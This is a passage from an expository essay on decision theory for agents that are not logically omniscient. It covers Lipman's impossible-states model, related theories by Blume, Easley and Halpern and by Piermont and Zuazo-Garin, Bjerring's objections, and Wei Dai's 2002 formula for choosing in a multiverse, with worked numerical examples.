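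The statements that are true in both of two possible states form an incomplete state, which leaves open whatever the two disagree about. Merging the two states instead gives an inconsistent one. Lipman notes that Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom introduced both ways of building impossible worlds in 1979 to study inconsistency. Suppose it is raining but not cold in one state and cold but not raining in the other. In the merged state, "it is raining" and "it is cold" are both true, and so are their denials, but "it is raining and cold" is false, because it is false in both of the original states. An agent that considers this state possible can draw the consequences of each statement but doesn't combine two statements. The card agent can't always draw the consequences of a single statement, since it doesn't see that $a$ implies $b$. Combining $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$ in these two ways yields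 only the empty state and the state in which everything is true, so it can't produce $\{a\}$.

Theorem 5 concerns an agent that recognises every logical equivalence. Suppose that for every non-empty set of possible states, the language has a statement that is true in exactly those states. Then the only impossible states the agent can need are incomplete states, formed from what possible states have in common, and perhaps one state in which everything is true.

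A perfect logician could need impossible states because Theorem 3 doesn't assume Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts should not depend on states where they pay the same. People often violate this principle. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first pair, so under the principle the preference should not reverse.

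No probabilities for the three colours can produce both preferences. Both become possible if we add an incomplete state, in which "black or yellow" is true but neither "black" nor "yellow" is. For example, red could have probability 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, and the incomplete state 1/3. A bet pays in the incomplete state only if it wins on both black and yellow.

| Bet of $100 on | Expected value |
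|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 |
| Black | 16.7 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 50 |

This matches both preferences. Lipman's result generalises earlier work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who showed that one way of modelling such preferences is equivalent to expected utility on a larger set of states.

A person who bets like this need not have missed any logical consequence, so an impossible state in the representation doesn't establish that the agent is logically ignorant. The evidence for logical ignorance is that the agent responds differently to two equivalent pieces of information.

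### Reasoners the model leaves out

Lipman acknowledges that the two conditions in Theorem 2 exclude some familiar kinds of limited reasoner. The first excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think. Suppose the agent has time for one calculation. If it hears that the number on the card is 83 × 97, it can work out that the number is 8,051. If it hears that the number is 8,051, it can work out that dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. But if it hears only 83 × 97, it runs out of time before it gets to the remainder. The agent can work out the second fact from the first and the third from the second, but not the third from the first.

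The formal definition makes this case a little more complicated than Lipman suggests. For 83 × 97 to count as conveying 8,051, hearing both must leave the agent with the same preferences as hearing only 83 × 97. An agent that heard both and used the time saved to do the division would probably have different preferences. Under the ordering, the agent would then count as not having seen that the number is 8,051, although it had. Either way, the model misdescribes an agent limited by time.

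The second condition excludes an agent for whom two reminders together do more than either does alone. Suppose someone has read a long contract in which one clause lets the buyer cancel if the price rises and another raises the price every January. Reminding the reader of either clause changes nothing, because the reader remembers it, but a reminder of both at once makes them notice that the buyer can cancel every January. The contract conveys each clause to this reader but not the pair, and no set of states can represent that. The model allows a reader who hears both clauses together and still misses the consequence, because the theorist can add a state in which both clauses are true and the consequence is false.

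Lipman also doubts that anyone could observe enough of an agent's preferences to test the model conclusively. The theorist needs to know how the agent ranks acts after each information set. An agent that has heard $b$ can't go back to having heard only $a$, so an experimenter would have to present the information in a different order or test other people who reason in the same way.

Another limit is that the extended state set is not unique. The card agent's preferences fit the incomplete state $\{a\}$, but they also fit the inconsistent state $\{a,c\}$, in which the number is both 8,051 and prime. If $\{a,c\}$ replaces $\{a\}$, keeping its probability of 1/2 but taking the payoffs of $\{c\}$, the box is still worth 200 after $b$, 66.7 after $a$ and 50 after nothing. Hearing $c$ now leaves two states instead of one, but every act pays the same in both, so the ranking of acts after $c$ doesn't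 change either. An observer therefore can't tell whether the agent has failed to notice that 8,051 is 83 × 97 or suspects that it is prime.

The most serious limit is that the function $h$ is, as Lipman says, unrestricted, even though it determines what the agent thinks it would get in the impossible states. The example assumed that the agent treats $\{a\}$ like $\{c\}$, which is natural for someone who fears that 8,051 is prime. But the theory would have allowed any other payoffs in those states, including payoffs that no one had offered.

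### What the probabilities measure

In Savage's theory, a theorist can infer an agent's probabilities from its bets because a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. If the agent prefers $100 in the event of rain to $100 in the event of sun, it must think rain more likely. The function $h$ removes the assumption of equal worth for impossible states. If the agent's choices suggest that such a state matters a great deal, either the state is probable or the payoffs there are large, and the theorist cannot tell which from the preferences.

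This is easy to check for the card agent. After hearing $a$, it ranks acts as though it gave the payoff in $\{c\}$ twice the weight of the payoff in $\{a,b\}$, and after hearing nothing, three times the weight. Any representation that reproduces these weights fits the agent's preferences. If each act pays $k$ times as much in $\{a\}$ as in $\{c\}$, the following numbers all give the same preferences.

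| Probability of $\{a,b\}$ | Probability of $\{c\}$ | Probability of $\{a\}$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

In the second row, for example, the box's payoff averages (200 + 0)/2 = 100 after $a$, while the sure $100 counts as 200 in the impossible state and averages (100 + 200)/2 = 150. The ratio is the same as 66.7 to 100, so the agent refuses the box. The impossible state can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

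The probabilities remain unsettled even if a sure $100 must pay $100 in every state, a restriction that may seem natural and would leave only the first row of the table. For example, $\{a,b\}$ could have probability 1/8, $\{c\}$ 1/4 and $\{a\}$ 5/8, with each act paying in $\{a\}$ one fifth of what it pays in $\{a,b\}$ plus four fifths of what it pays in $\{c\}$. A sure $100 then still pays $100 everywhere, the box pays 40 in $\{a\}$, and the box's value after hearing $a$ is (25 + 25)/0.75, or 66.7 as before.

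Lipman's proof of Theorem 3 relies on this freedom. In the version where $\Phi$ contains a contradiction, he gives every extended state the same probability and sets utility equal to money. All the information about the agent then has to go into $h$. For each state $\pi$ in his construction, he takes a utility function $U_\pi$ that ranks acts as the agent does after hearing $\pi$. Working down from the largest states to the smallest, he sets

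$$h(f)(\pi) = U_\pi(f) - \sum_{s^* \supsetneq \pi} h(f)(s^*)$$

where the sum covers all the larger states that contain $\pi$. The payoff in $\pi$ is whatever is needed to make the total over $S^*(\pi)$ come to $U_\pi(f)$. Dividing by the number of states gives an average that ranks acts in the right order, whatever that order was.

The version of the proof for the card agent uses the same method. It has four states, each with probability 1/4, including the one in which none of the three statements is true. If $U_\pi$ is the dollar value from the original example, the payoffs are as follows.

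| State | Box | Sure $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ | 200 | 100 |
| $\{c\}$ | 0 | 100 |
| $\{a\}$ | −133.3 | 0 |
| $\varnothing$ | −16.7 | −100 |

After hearing $a$, the agent averages the first and third rows and gets 33.3 for the box and 50 for the sure $100, so it correctly chooses the sure $100. The payoffs behind this choice look wrong because they include a $133.30 loss from the box and a $100 debt from the sure $100, neither of which was part of the offer. These figures are just the difference between the agent's actual preferences and what the larger states already account for.

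The probabilities and payoffs in the impossible states are chosen together to reproduce the agent's rankings, so the preferences don't determine a degree of belief in any logical falsehood. The preferences do constrain which statements go together in the agent's states, and these constraints make up most of the model's content. A decision theory such as Dai's, in which an agent weighs inconsistent descriptions of the multiverse by their probability, needs another source for those probabilities.

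### Describing acts in words

The freedom in $h$ comes from defining acts on possible states only. Someone could describe the box as paying $200 if the number is 83 × 97, or as paying $200 if the number is 8,051. An agent that has heard $a$ and can't factor would be unsure about the first box and certain of winning with the second. In Lipman's model the two boxes are the same act, because they pay the same in $\{a,b\}$ and in $\{c\}$, so the agent has to value them equally. The example in effect assumed the first description by letting the box pay nothing in $\{a\}$.

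Lipman suggests defining acts on statements instead. He compares them to contracts, which set out in words what each party gets. A contract might guarantee someone the same income in every possible state, but if they can't follow all its clauses, they may still see it as risky and prefer a simpler one.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, develop a theory of this kind. Their agent chooses between short programs such as "if this test is true, do one thing, otherwise do another", and the theorist derives both the states and the outcomes from the agent's preferences. They apply the theory to an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients out of 100 who survived, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the figures gave the number who died. In the theory, "90 live"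 and "10 die" are separate tests, and an agent need not treat them as equivalent.

They allow states in which a test and its negation are both true or both false, to cover agents that miss logical truths. In the card example, this means that in $\{a\}$ the program "if the number is 83 × 97, pay $200, otherwise pay nothing" pays nothing, because $b$ is false, and the program with 8,051 in the test pays $200. With the original probabilities, an agent that hears $a$ values the first program at 66.7 and the second at 200. Blume and colleagues write that "there is nothing unique about the state space chosen", although they give a standard way to construct one when the agent interprets "and" and "not" correctly.

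Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, do obtain a unique set of states, using bets that pay a fixed prize if at least one of several statements is true. Suppose a bet already pays if $\psi$ is true. If the agent never sees any value in adding $\varphi$ to the winning statements, whatever other statements the bet includes, it must think that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$. The theorist uses all the implications the agent perceives to work out a set of states and which statements are true in each.

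Piermont and Zuazo-Garin object that Lipman studies how agents recognise equivalence, not implication. This is only partly fair, since his ordering does detect whether an agent sees a genuine implication, as with the card agent's failure to get from $a$ to $b$. But his agents can never perceive an implication that doesn't exist, because he counts them as recognising that two information sets are equivalent only if the sets really are. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin can represent such mistakes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. One suggested explanation is that people read "and" as "or". Someone who did so would think that "Linda is a bank teller" implies "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist", and would see no point in adding the first statement to a bet on the second.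 Another explanation is that people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case they would see a point in adding the first statement.

Their approach also limits what an act can pay in an impossible state. For example, one act pays 3 if Linda is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. On the second explanation, "feminist bank teller" and "not a bank teller" are both true in one state, where the act could pay 3 or 1 but not −133.3. In their theory, a cautious agent prefers one act to another only if it does better on every reading of both. A second act pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she isn't. It pays more than the first in every possible state, but the cautious agent definitely prefers it only if the impossible state has a probability below one half.

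Neither theory can handle the agent that runs out of time, because both treat seeing an implication as one set of states lying inside another. An agent that sees that one statement implies a second, and that the second implies a third, must then also see that the first implies the third. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin do allow an agent to improve its reasoning without hearing anything new. Suppose the card agent suddenly realises that 8,051 is 83 × 97. No state disappears, but $b$ becomes true in the state where only $a$ was true before. If the probabilities stay the same, the states in which the number is 83 × 97 now have total probability 3/4. An agent that has heard nothing about the card then values the box at 150 instead of 50, and takes it.

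## What happens when Lipman's model is applied to the multiverse

Lipman's model worked for the card because the number on the card could be either of two kinds. If every consistent universe exists and logic determines what each contains, the multiverse has only one possible state, its true description. So the model can't represent the agent Dai needs, even though Dai based his agent's lack of logical omniscience on Lipman's paper. Lipman doesn't discuss a multiverse, but this conclusion follows from applying his definitions to one.

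### One possible state

With only one possible state, an act in Lipman's model is just the sum it actually pays. The box that holds $200 unless the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 therefore counts as the same act as $200 in cash, as it did in Savage's theory.

Impossible states can't separate the box from the cash. The function $h$ gives each act its payoffs in the impossible states, but by then the box and the cash are already one act:

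$$\text{box} = \$200 \;\Rightarrow\; h(\text{box}) = h(\$200)$$

An agent that took $100 instead of the box would therefore also have to prefer $100 to $200 in cash. Lipman writes in his introduction that turning down the box shows the agent thinks the digit might be 1, but his formal model can't represent that preference for anyone who prefers more money to less.

A second box makes the problem worse. Suppose it holds $200 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. It is in fact empty, so the model treats it as the same act as $0. An agent that wrongly suspects that the digit is 1 may prefer this box to the original one, which ranks $0 above $200. The agent will also prefer $200 in cash to nothing, which ranks $200 above $0. The model then can't give the agent a ranking at all.

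The model also represents every agent that always prefers more money as logically omniscient. With one possible state $s$, $S(I) = \{s\}$ for every information set $I$, so all information sets are logically equivalent. If the agent prefers larger sums whatever it hears, its ranking never changes, and every pair of information sets is a recognised equivalence. An extended state set must then satisfy

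$$S^*(I) = S^*(\varnothing) = S^* \quad \text{for every } I$$

Every truth the agent could hear is already true in all its extended states, so hearing it rules out none of them. Under this representation, even an agent that can't add two and two would count as knowing every theorem.

The two-universe example leads to the same dilemma as before. If both outputs are consistent with the agent's definition, each yields 14 in the one possible state, so they are the same act. If the agent is the fixed program that outputs 1, the possible state includes the fact that it outputs 1, and the model doesn't determine what "output 2" yields there. Lipman, like Savage, keeps the agent's choice out of the states. A theorist who enters 4 assumes an answer to the counterpossible question of what would happen if the agent output 2.

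Treating locations as states, with one possible state for each place the agent might be, helps a little. "My universe contains 8,051 stars" can be true in one universe and false in another, so the agent could hear that its universe has 8,051 stars and fail to infer that the number is 83 × 97, as it did with the card. But the list of universes that exist is the same everywhere, and so is the digit, so the box still pays $200 in every possible state. Lipman's proof that a representation exists also assumes finitely many possible states, so an agent that might be in any of infinitely many universes would require a different proof.

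A theorist could instead relax the standard of consistency, which Lipman leaves open. If only violations of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") count as inconsistent, then "the digit is 1" counts as consistent, and the box no longer pays $200 in every state. But the added states are still arithmetically impossible, and they are now part of the choice problem itself. The agent has to rank acts across all of them, which Lipman wanted to avoid.

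### Choosing between programs

The collapse happens because acts are functions on possible states. Defining acts on statements, as Lipman suggests in closing, removes the cause, because "$200 if the digit is not 1" and "$200" are different sentences even though they pay the same.

Blume and colleagues build programs from a finite list of primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite list of primitive choices, such as taking $200. Let $t$ be "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1". The original box is the program "if $t$ then $0 else $200", and the second box, with the payoffs reversed, is "if $t$ then $200 else $0".

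| Program | Pays if $t$ is true | Pays if $t$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $0 | $200 |
| Reversed box | $200 | $0 |
| $200 in cash | $200 | $200 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The theorist observes only how the agent ranks programs. The main condition on the ranking, cancellation, applies when two lists of programs of equal length pay the same amounts, perhaps in a different order, under every way of answering the tests. It rules out the agent liking every program in one list at least as much as its counterpart in the other, and at least one program more.

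In the table, one box pays $200 and the other pays $0 whatever the digit is, which are also the payoffs from getting the cash and getting nothing. So if the agent thinks the box is at least as good as $200, it must think that getting nothing is at least as good as getting the reversed box. This is sensible, because only someone sure that the digit isn't 1 should value the box that highly.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent able to compare all the programs satisfies cancellation if and only if its ranking can be represented by expected utility, using some finite set of states, a probability distribution and a utility function. If the agent can't compare some programs, a stronger form of cancellation gives a similar result with a set of probabilities and utilities. The agent then prefers one program to another only when every member of the set gives that ranking.

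Whether two descriptions count as equivalent depends on the agent's theory, which is Blume and colleagues' term for the list of tests the agent assumes to be true. If two programs pay the same under every set of answers the theory allows, the agent must be indifferent between them. An agent whose theory includes "the digit is not 1" has to value the box at $200, but an agent without that axiom can value it at $180. A logically omniscient agent's theory would include every mathematical truth, so it would allow only one answer to $t$, and each program would be equivalent to what it actually pays. In Blume and colleagues' model this collapse affects only the omniscient agent, whereas in Lipman's it affects every agent.

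The agent that values the box at $180 may be fully competent at propositional logic, which treats $t$ as a single unanalysed sentence. Modelling weaker reasoners requires states in which a test and its negation are both true or both false. For these reasoners, Blume and colleagues restrict programs to a finite list of tests, and their representation theorems still hold with almost the same proofs. They also cite a 1993 experiment in which people offered more for insurance covering hospital stays due to "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering stays for any reason.

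The agent's ranking may still leave its probabilities wide open. Suppose it prefers $200 to the box, the box to the reversed box, and the reversed box to nothing. Any probability for $t$ between 0 and 0.5 fits. Lotteries with known chances, which Blume and colleagues also allow, can settle the matter. If money is worth the same to the agent whatever the digit is, and the box is exactly as good as a 90% chance of $200, then

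$$(1 - P(t))\,u(200) + P(t)\,u(0) = 0.9\,u(200) + 0.1\,u(0)$$

so $P(t) = 0.1$. Lipman's model couldn't yield such a number, because $h$ left the payoffs in impossible states open, whereas a program specifies them. In a multiverse where logic settles everything else, the known chances would have to come from the agent's uncertainty about its location.

Like Lipman's model, this method only describes an agent. It requires the agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but doesn't otherwise specify which probability the agent should give the digit.

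### Betting on statements

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's bets on lists of statements are simpler than programs. The box is a $200 bet on $N$, "the digit is not 1", and $200 in cash is a $200 bet on a statement the agent finds obvious, such as $T$, "1 + 1 = 2".

Suppose the agent would rather take a bet that wins if either $N$ or $T$ is true than a bet on $N$ alone. Then it doesn't see that $N$ must be true whenever $T$ is. An omniscient agent would see no value in adding $T$, because a bet on $N$ is already sure to win.

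Their main theorem assumes very little about the agent. It must rank each bet at least as high as itself, and if it ranks one bet at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it must rank the first at least as high as the third. There is then a set of states that matches the implications the agent sees. Writing $W(\varphi)$ for the states in which $\varphi$ is true,

$$W(\varphi) \subseteq W(\psi) \iff \text{the agent sees } \varphi \text{ as implying } \psi$$

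Let $D$ be "the digit is 1". Suppose the agent sees that $N$ and $D$ can't both be true and thinks that holding a bet on each is as good as a bet on $T$. The smallest set of states that fits has two members, one where $T$ and $N$ are true and one where $T$ and $D$ are true. The second state is arithmetically impossible, but the approach avoids the collapse because the theorist derives the states from the agent's judgments about bets, without first listing which states are possible.

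The agent's choices determine the set of states only within limits. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that if the agent distinguishes finitely many bets, there is a smallest set and a largest set that fit those choices, and any set between them fits too. For the box, the largest set includes an incomplete state in which a bet on $N$ and $D$ together wins, although neither statement is true on its own. No bet can reveal whether the agent has such a state in mind.

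The model needs no special treatment for equivalent descriptions. An agent recognises every logical equivalence exactly when equivalent statements are true in the same states. If the agent in the example met that condition, $N$ and $T$ would be true in the same states, and the box would be worth as much as the cash. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin state separate conditions for recognising one-way implications and for understanding "and", "or" and "not", so a theorist can test which kind of mistake an agent makes. The theorem gives states but no probabilities. If the agent also maximises expected payoff and values $200 on $N$ exactly as much as $180 on $T$, the agent gives $N$ a probability of 0.9.

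Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply the theory to a voting experiment adapted from work by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. A colour is red or blue with equal probability. A person and two computers vote on which it is, and the person wins $20 if the majority is right. The computers know the colour, but the person has only an unreliable hint. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3. The person's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the colour is blue, so the person should vote blue regardless of the hint. Even after 40 rounds, 80% of people failed to reason this way.

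Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's explanation is that these people don't see that "my vote decides the result" implies "the colour is blue". If so, they should pay extra to add the first statement to a bet on the second. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin make the testable prediction that this extra value will disappear once people see the computers split. The January 2026 version of their paper lists several other theories in which agents choose between sentences, including one that Guerdjikova and colleagues published in 2025.

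### An agent's statements about its own output

The voters missed an implication about when their choice mattered, but they did not bet on the choice itself. Neither Blume and colleagues nor Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss an agent that bets on its own choice. We can still add the test "I output 2" to a program and see what follows.

Blume and colleagues call a test null if the agent is indifferent to what it would receive if the test were true. Any test that contradicts the agent's theory is null. If the fixed program's theory implies that it outputs 1, then "I output 2" is null, and the program is indifferent between receiving 4 units and receiving 400 if it outputs 2. This indifference corresponds to the fraction 0/0 in the standard formula. If the theory leaves the program's output open, the test need not be null, and the program can prefer the 400.

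This still doesn't determine what the program should output. Blume and colleagues assign every choice an outcome in every state, so "output 2" must have an outcome even in states where "I output 2" is false. A program deciding on its output has to compare the states where it outputs 1 with the states where it outputs 2. Replacing functions with descriptions solves the problem of the box, but the agent's choice is still treated as separate from the state, as it was for Savage's farmer.

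### Whether impossible states allow too much

A theorist who adds impossible states has to decide how illogical they may be. *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (Bjerring, 2013) argues that no limit works well for agents that are competent but not omniscient. Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if a single application of a simple rule yields a contradiction, and subtly inconsistent if it takes more. A competent agent should always reject a blatantly inconsistent state but might accept a subtly inconsistent one. Bjerring proved that if a set of states contains any impossible states, some of them must be incomplete or blatantly inconsistent.

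The digit example shows why. A full calculation of the digit is a list of lines, each following from earlier lines by one simple step, that ends with "the digit is not 1". Suppose that in some complete state the calculation's starting assumptions are true but the digit is 1. Then some line of the calculation must be the first false one. It might be "7 × 8 = 56", for instance, in a state where 7 × 8 is 54. That line follows in one step from earlier lines, which are all true. Because the state is complete, the line's negation is also true, so one step is enough to expose the contradiction.

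Bjerring's own proof is for propositional logic. Suppose a complete state contains no blatant contradiction. Then it can't contain both a sentence and its negation, or all three of $A$, "if $A$ then $B$" and "not $B$", since $B$ follows from the first two in one step. If it contains "not (if $A$ then $B$)", it must also contain $A$ and "not $B$", because both follow from it in one step. The state therefore follows the ordinary truth tables for "not" and "if", so it is consistent.

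This proof doesn't apply to incomplete states, but they have a similar problem. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper consider states that contain every easy consequence of what is true in them. If the starting assumptions of a calculation are true in such a state, so is each following line, up to the digit. An agent that believes every easy consequence of its beliefs therefore believes every consequence. The agent with time for only one calculation failed to fit Lipman's model for much the same reason.

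Bjerring and Skipper also reject requiring states to obey a weaker logic. The agent would then be omniscient about the weaker logic, which is no more realistic. And a computer program that searches for proofs in classical logic uses only classical rules, but runs out of time.

The alternative is to let any set of sentences be a state. Bjerring objects that the states then guarantee no competence, because an agent could believe "it is raining and cold" without believing "it is raining". This matters less for decision theory, because Lipman and his successors derive the states from the agent's choices, so the states will reflect any competence the agent has. But the argument about easy steps still applies to those choices, so any agent short of omniscience must miss an easy step somewhere.

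Mark Jago has defended agents of this kind. In a passage that Bjerring quotes, he says an agent can be rational if it can reason by certain rules and does so as far as its resources allow. Such an agent may miss a step because it lacks time or memory rather than because it is irrational. In later work he argues that a rational agent always misses some easy step, but that it is indeterminate which one.

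Bjerring and Skipper reply by distinguishing what an agent believes from what it can infer. Someone who knows the first 50 lines of a calculation may not yet believe line 51, but can work it out as soon as anyone asks. The person then believes line 51 and can use it to work out line 52. They can answer every such question without having believed all the answers from the start. An agent's beliefs at any moment may therefore have obvious gaps, and its competence lies in how it fills them. Mai (2024) has since developed a similar logic.

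The objection limits which descriptions of the multiverse Dai's agent can use. Suppose the fixed program considers a complete description in which it outputs 2. The description includes a record of the program's run, and somewhere in that record the program must do something its code doesn't allow, such as finding that 4 is larger than 10. If the program gives probability zero to every description with such an error, it gives probability zero to outputting 2 and can't compare its options.

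The program could avoid this by not checking the record, but an incomplete description seems to suit the purpose better. It would include output 2 and the 4 units of value but leave out how the program arrived at its output, because that is the deliberation the program is still carrying out. Dai's 2001 oracle needed the same gap in its simulations.

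## Dai's formula for choosing in a multiverse

Dai's message of August 2002 gives a method for choosing with such descriptions. He called it a framework because it left many details open, but he expected any decision theory for a multiverse to look something like it. For each strategy, the agent assumes that everyone who might be in its position follows that strategy, then checks whether it would do better by switching to another.

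### The parts of the formula

An observer moment is one observer at one time in one universe. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know which multiverse description is true or which observer moment it is at. To test a strategy $a$, it needs the following.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | The strategies the agent can choose from |
| $S$ | Descriptions of the whole multiverse, of which exactly one is true and some may be inconsistent |
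| $P(s)$ | The probability that description $s$ is true, assuming that every observer moment the agent might be at chooses $a$ |
| $M_s$ | The observer moments the agent might be at if $s$ is true |
| $P_m(m)$ | The probability that the agent is at $m$ if $s$ is true |
| $C_s$ | The possible consequence functions if $s$ is true |
| $P_c(c)$ | The probability that $c$ is the correct consequence function if $s$ is true |
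| $u_s(m)$ | How good it is that $s$ is true, from the standpoint of $m$ |

Since a full description of the multiverse includes the agent's act, a different act means a different description. A consequence function $c$ gives that description. Suppose the agent is at $m$ and chooses $a'$ instead of $a$, while all other observer moments still choose $a$. Then $c(m,a')$ is a pair $(s',m')$, where $s'$ describes the resulting multiverse and $m'$ is the moment in $s'$ that corresponds to $m$. The agent may be unsure what its acts would change, so there can be several such functions, each with its own probability. Dai wrote that all the causal assumptions belong here and that how to derive them was an open question.

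To find the expected utility of switching to $a'$, the agent works out one product for each combination of a description $s$, a moment $m$ it might then be at and a consequence function $c$ that might then be correct. With $s'$ and $m'$ as given by $c$, the total is

$$EU(a') = \sum_{s,\,m,\,c} u_{s'}(m')\,P(s)\,P_m(m)\,P_c(c)$$

The agent calculates this for every strategy, including $a$ itself. If no strategy scores higher than $a$, then $a$ is an equilibrium strategy and passes the test.

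### A bet on an unproved conjecture

Suppose an agent can bet on an unproved mathematical conjecture, which it gives a probability of 0.7. If the conjecture is true, the agent is equally likely to be at either of two observer moments, and the bet pays 10 at one and 2 at the other. If the conjecture is false, the agent could be at only one moment, and the bet loses 12. Not betting always yields 0.

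To test betting, the agent assumes that every moment it might be at bets. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the description in which the conjecture is true and everyone bets, and 0.3 to the one in which it is false and everyone bets. If the agent is sure how its bet pays, there is only one consequence function, and

$$EU(\text{bet}) = 0.7\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2) + 0.3 \times (-12) = 4.2 - 3.6 = 0.6$$

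If the agent abstains instead, the consequence function returns a description in which it has no bet. That description has utility 0, so betting passes the test. The payoff from betting is the same if everyone else abstains, so abstaining fails the test because switching to betting would raise the agent's score from 0 to 0.6.

The calculation combines two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.7 is logical uncertainty, which a proof would remove. The two probabilities of 0.5 are location uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew all of mathematics.

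### Why every strategy ties for an omniscient agent

The formula allows a short proof that all of an omniscient agent's strategies tie. If every consistent universe exists and logic settles what each contains, only one description of the multiverse is consistent. Call it $s^*$, and suppose that an omniscient agent admits no other description, so that $S = \{s^*\}$. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so $P(s^*) = 1$. A consequence function has to return a member of $S$, so it returns $s^*$ for every strategy. The moment in $s^*$ that corresponds to $m$ is $m$ itself. The probabilities of the consequence functions also add up to 1, which leaves

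$$EU(a') = \sum_{m \in M_{s^*}} P_m(m)\,u_{s^*}(m)$$

The strategy $a'$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every strategy has the same expected utility.

Suppose, for example, that the conjecture is true and that everyone bets in the one consistent description. The agent gets 6 on average from betting. It applies the consequence function to find what it would get by abstaining, but the function can only return the description in which the agent bets, so abstaining also scores 6.

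This tie appears only when an agent that is certain about the conjecture also lacks descriptions of the choice it doesn't make. If it still has descriptions in which it bets and descriptions in which it abstains, betting scores 6 when it is sure the conjecture is true and −12 when it is sure the conjecture is false, and abstaining scores 0 either way. At most one description is consistent, so an agent that compares a description in which it bets with one in which it abstains is using at least one impossible description.

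However, the agent doesn't have to believe the impossible description, because the formula multiplies the utility of $s'$ by the probability of $s$, the description the agent started from. An agent certain that it bets could give probability zero to every description in which it abstains and still find that abstaining would bring 0, as long as its consequence function can return one of those descriptions. It could then test betting and see that betting passes, but it could not test abstaining, because it would have to assume that it abstains, which it knows to be false.

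So the proof depends on omniscience removing impossible descriptions from $S$ as well as from the agent's beliefs. Dai probably intended this, since he allows inconsistent descriptions in order to represent an agent that isn't omniscient. Keeping them for an omniscient agent would require a theory of counterpossibles to determine which impossible description correctly answers "what if I abstained?"

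The proof also assumes that $m$ corresponds to itself. In the two-universe example, suppose the agent's definition allows both outputs, so $s^*$ contains one instance that outputs 1 and another that outputs 2. We could let "the moment corresponding to $m$ if it outputs 2" be the instance that outputs 2. An agent that cares only about its own universe would then score output 1 at 10 and output 2 at 4, which is Lewis's reply to Adams in Dai's notation. But Dai's functions are meant to describe what the multiverse would be like if the agent chose differently, not where else in the same multiverse the agent might be. His $P(s)$ also assumes that all the moments choose alike, which is false in this $s^*$.

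### Why the agent looks for an equilibrium

Dai tested strategies against themselves because the observer moments an agent might be at can have different utility functions. What is best for one may be bad for another, and the agent doesn't know which one it is. He had reached this view in the weeks before, while trying to refute the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, withdrew his objection after two weeks and explained in July that he had forgotten to apply game theory.

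In Dai's example, two copies of one person, A and B, choose prizes for the original. If A chooses option 1, the original wins a good television; if not, a worse one. If B chooses option 1, the original wins a stereo; if not, a good television. The original likes the good television best and the stereo least, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. The copies want what the original wants, and neither knows whether it is A or B.

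Suppose the prizes on their own are worth 5 for the good television, 3 for the worse one and 2 for the stereo. A copy that considers only its own prize gets an average of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 from option 1 and (3 + 5)/2 = 4 from option 2, so it chooses option 2. Both copies reason the same way, so the original ends up with two televisions. The copies should have considered what the prizes are worth together, which we can set as follows.

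| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | Good television and stereo: 10 | Two good televisions: 7 |
| A chooses 2 | Worse television and stereo: 4 | One television of each kind: 6 |

If both copies choose option 1, each gets 10. A copy that switches to option 2 alone gets 4 if it is A and 7 if it is B, an average of 5.5, so option 1 is an equilibrium. Option 2 is also an equilibrium, because each copy gets 6 if both choose it, and a copy that switches alone gets an average of 5.5. Dai noticed that there could be more than one equilibrium and said that the copies could agree on the better one in advance, or reach it without communicating. His August formula checks whether a strategy is an equilibrium but has no rule for choosing between several.

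The copies could avoid the problem if each considered itself to be both A and B, since it would then only compare 10 with 6. Dai rejected this as a general method because of a case he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Two different people have temporarily forgotten who they are, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. Someone who considers themselves to be both people will cooperate, which Dai thought was wrong for two people who care only about their own sentences. The equilibrium test gives the answer he wanted, which is to defect. Cooperating fails the test because, if the other person cooperates, switching to defection cuts the sentence from one year to three months. Defecting passes because, if the other person defects, switching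 to cooperation raises the sentence from five years to ten.

Finney objected that the test makes no sense for exact copies. If A and B are the same deterministic program in the same state, they can't choose differently, and only two of the four boxes in the table are possible. Dai agreed the next day that such copies don't need game theory and that each should consider itself to be both. He said that the amnesiacs were not copies of each other and that his analysis had not assumed the copies were deterministic.

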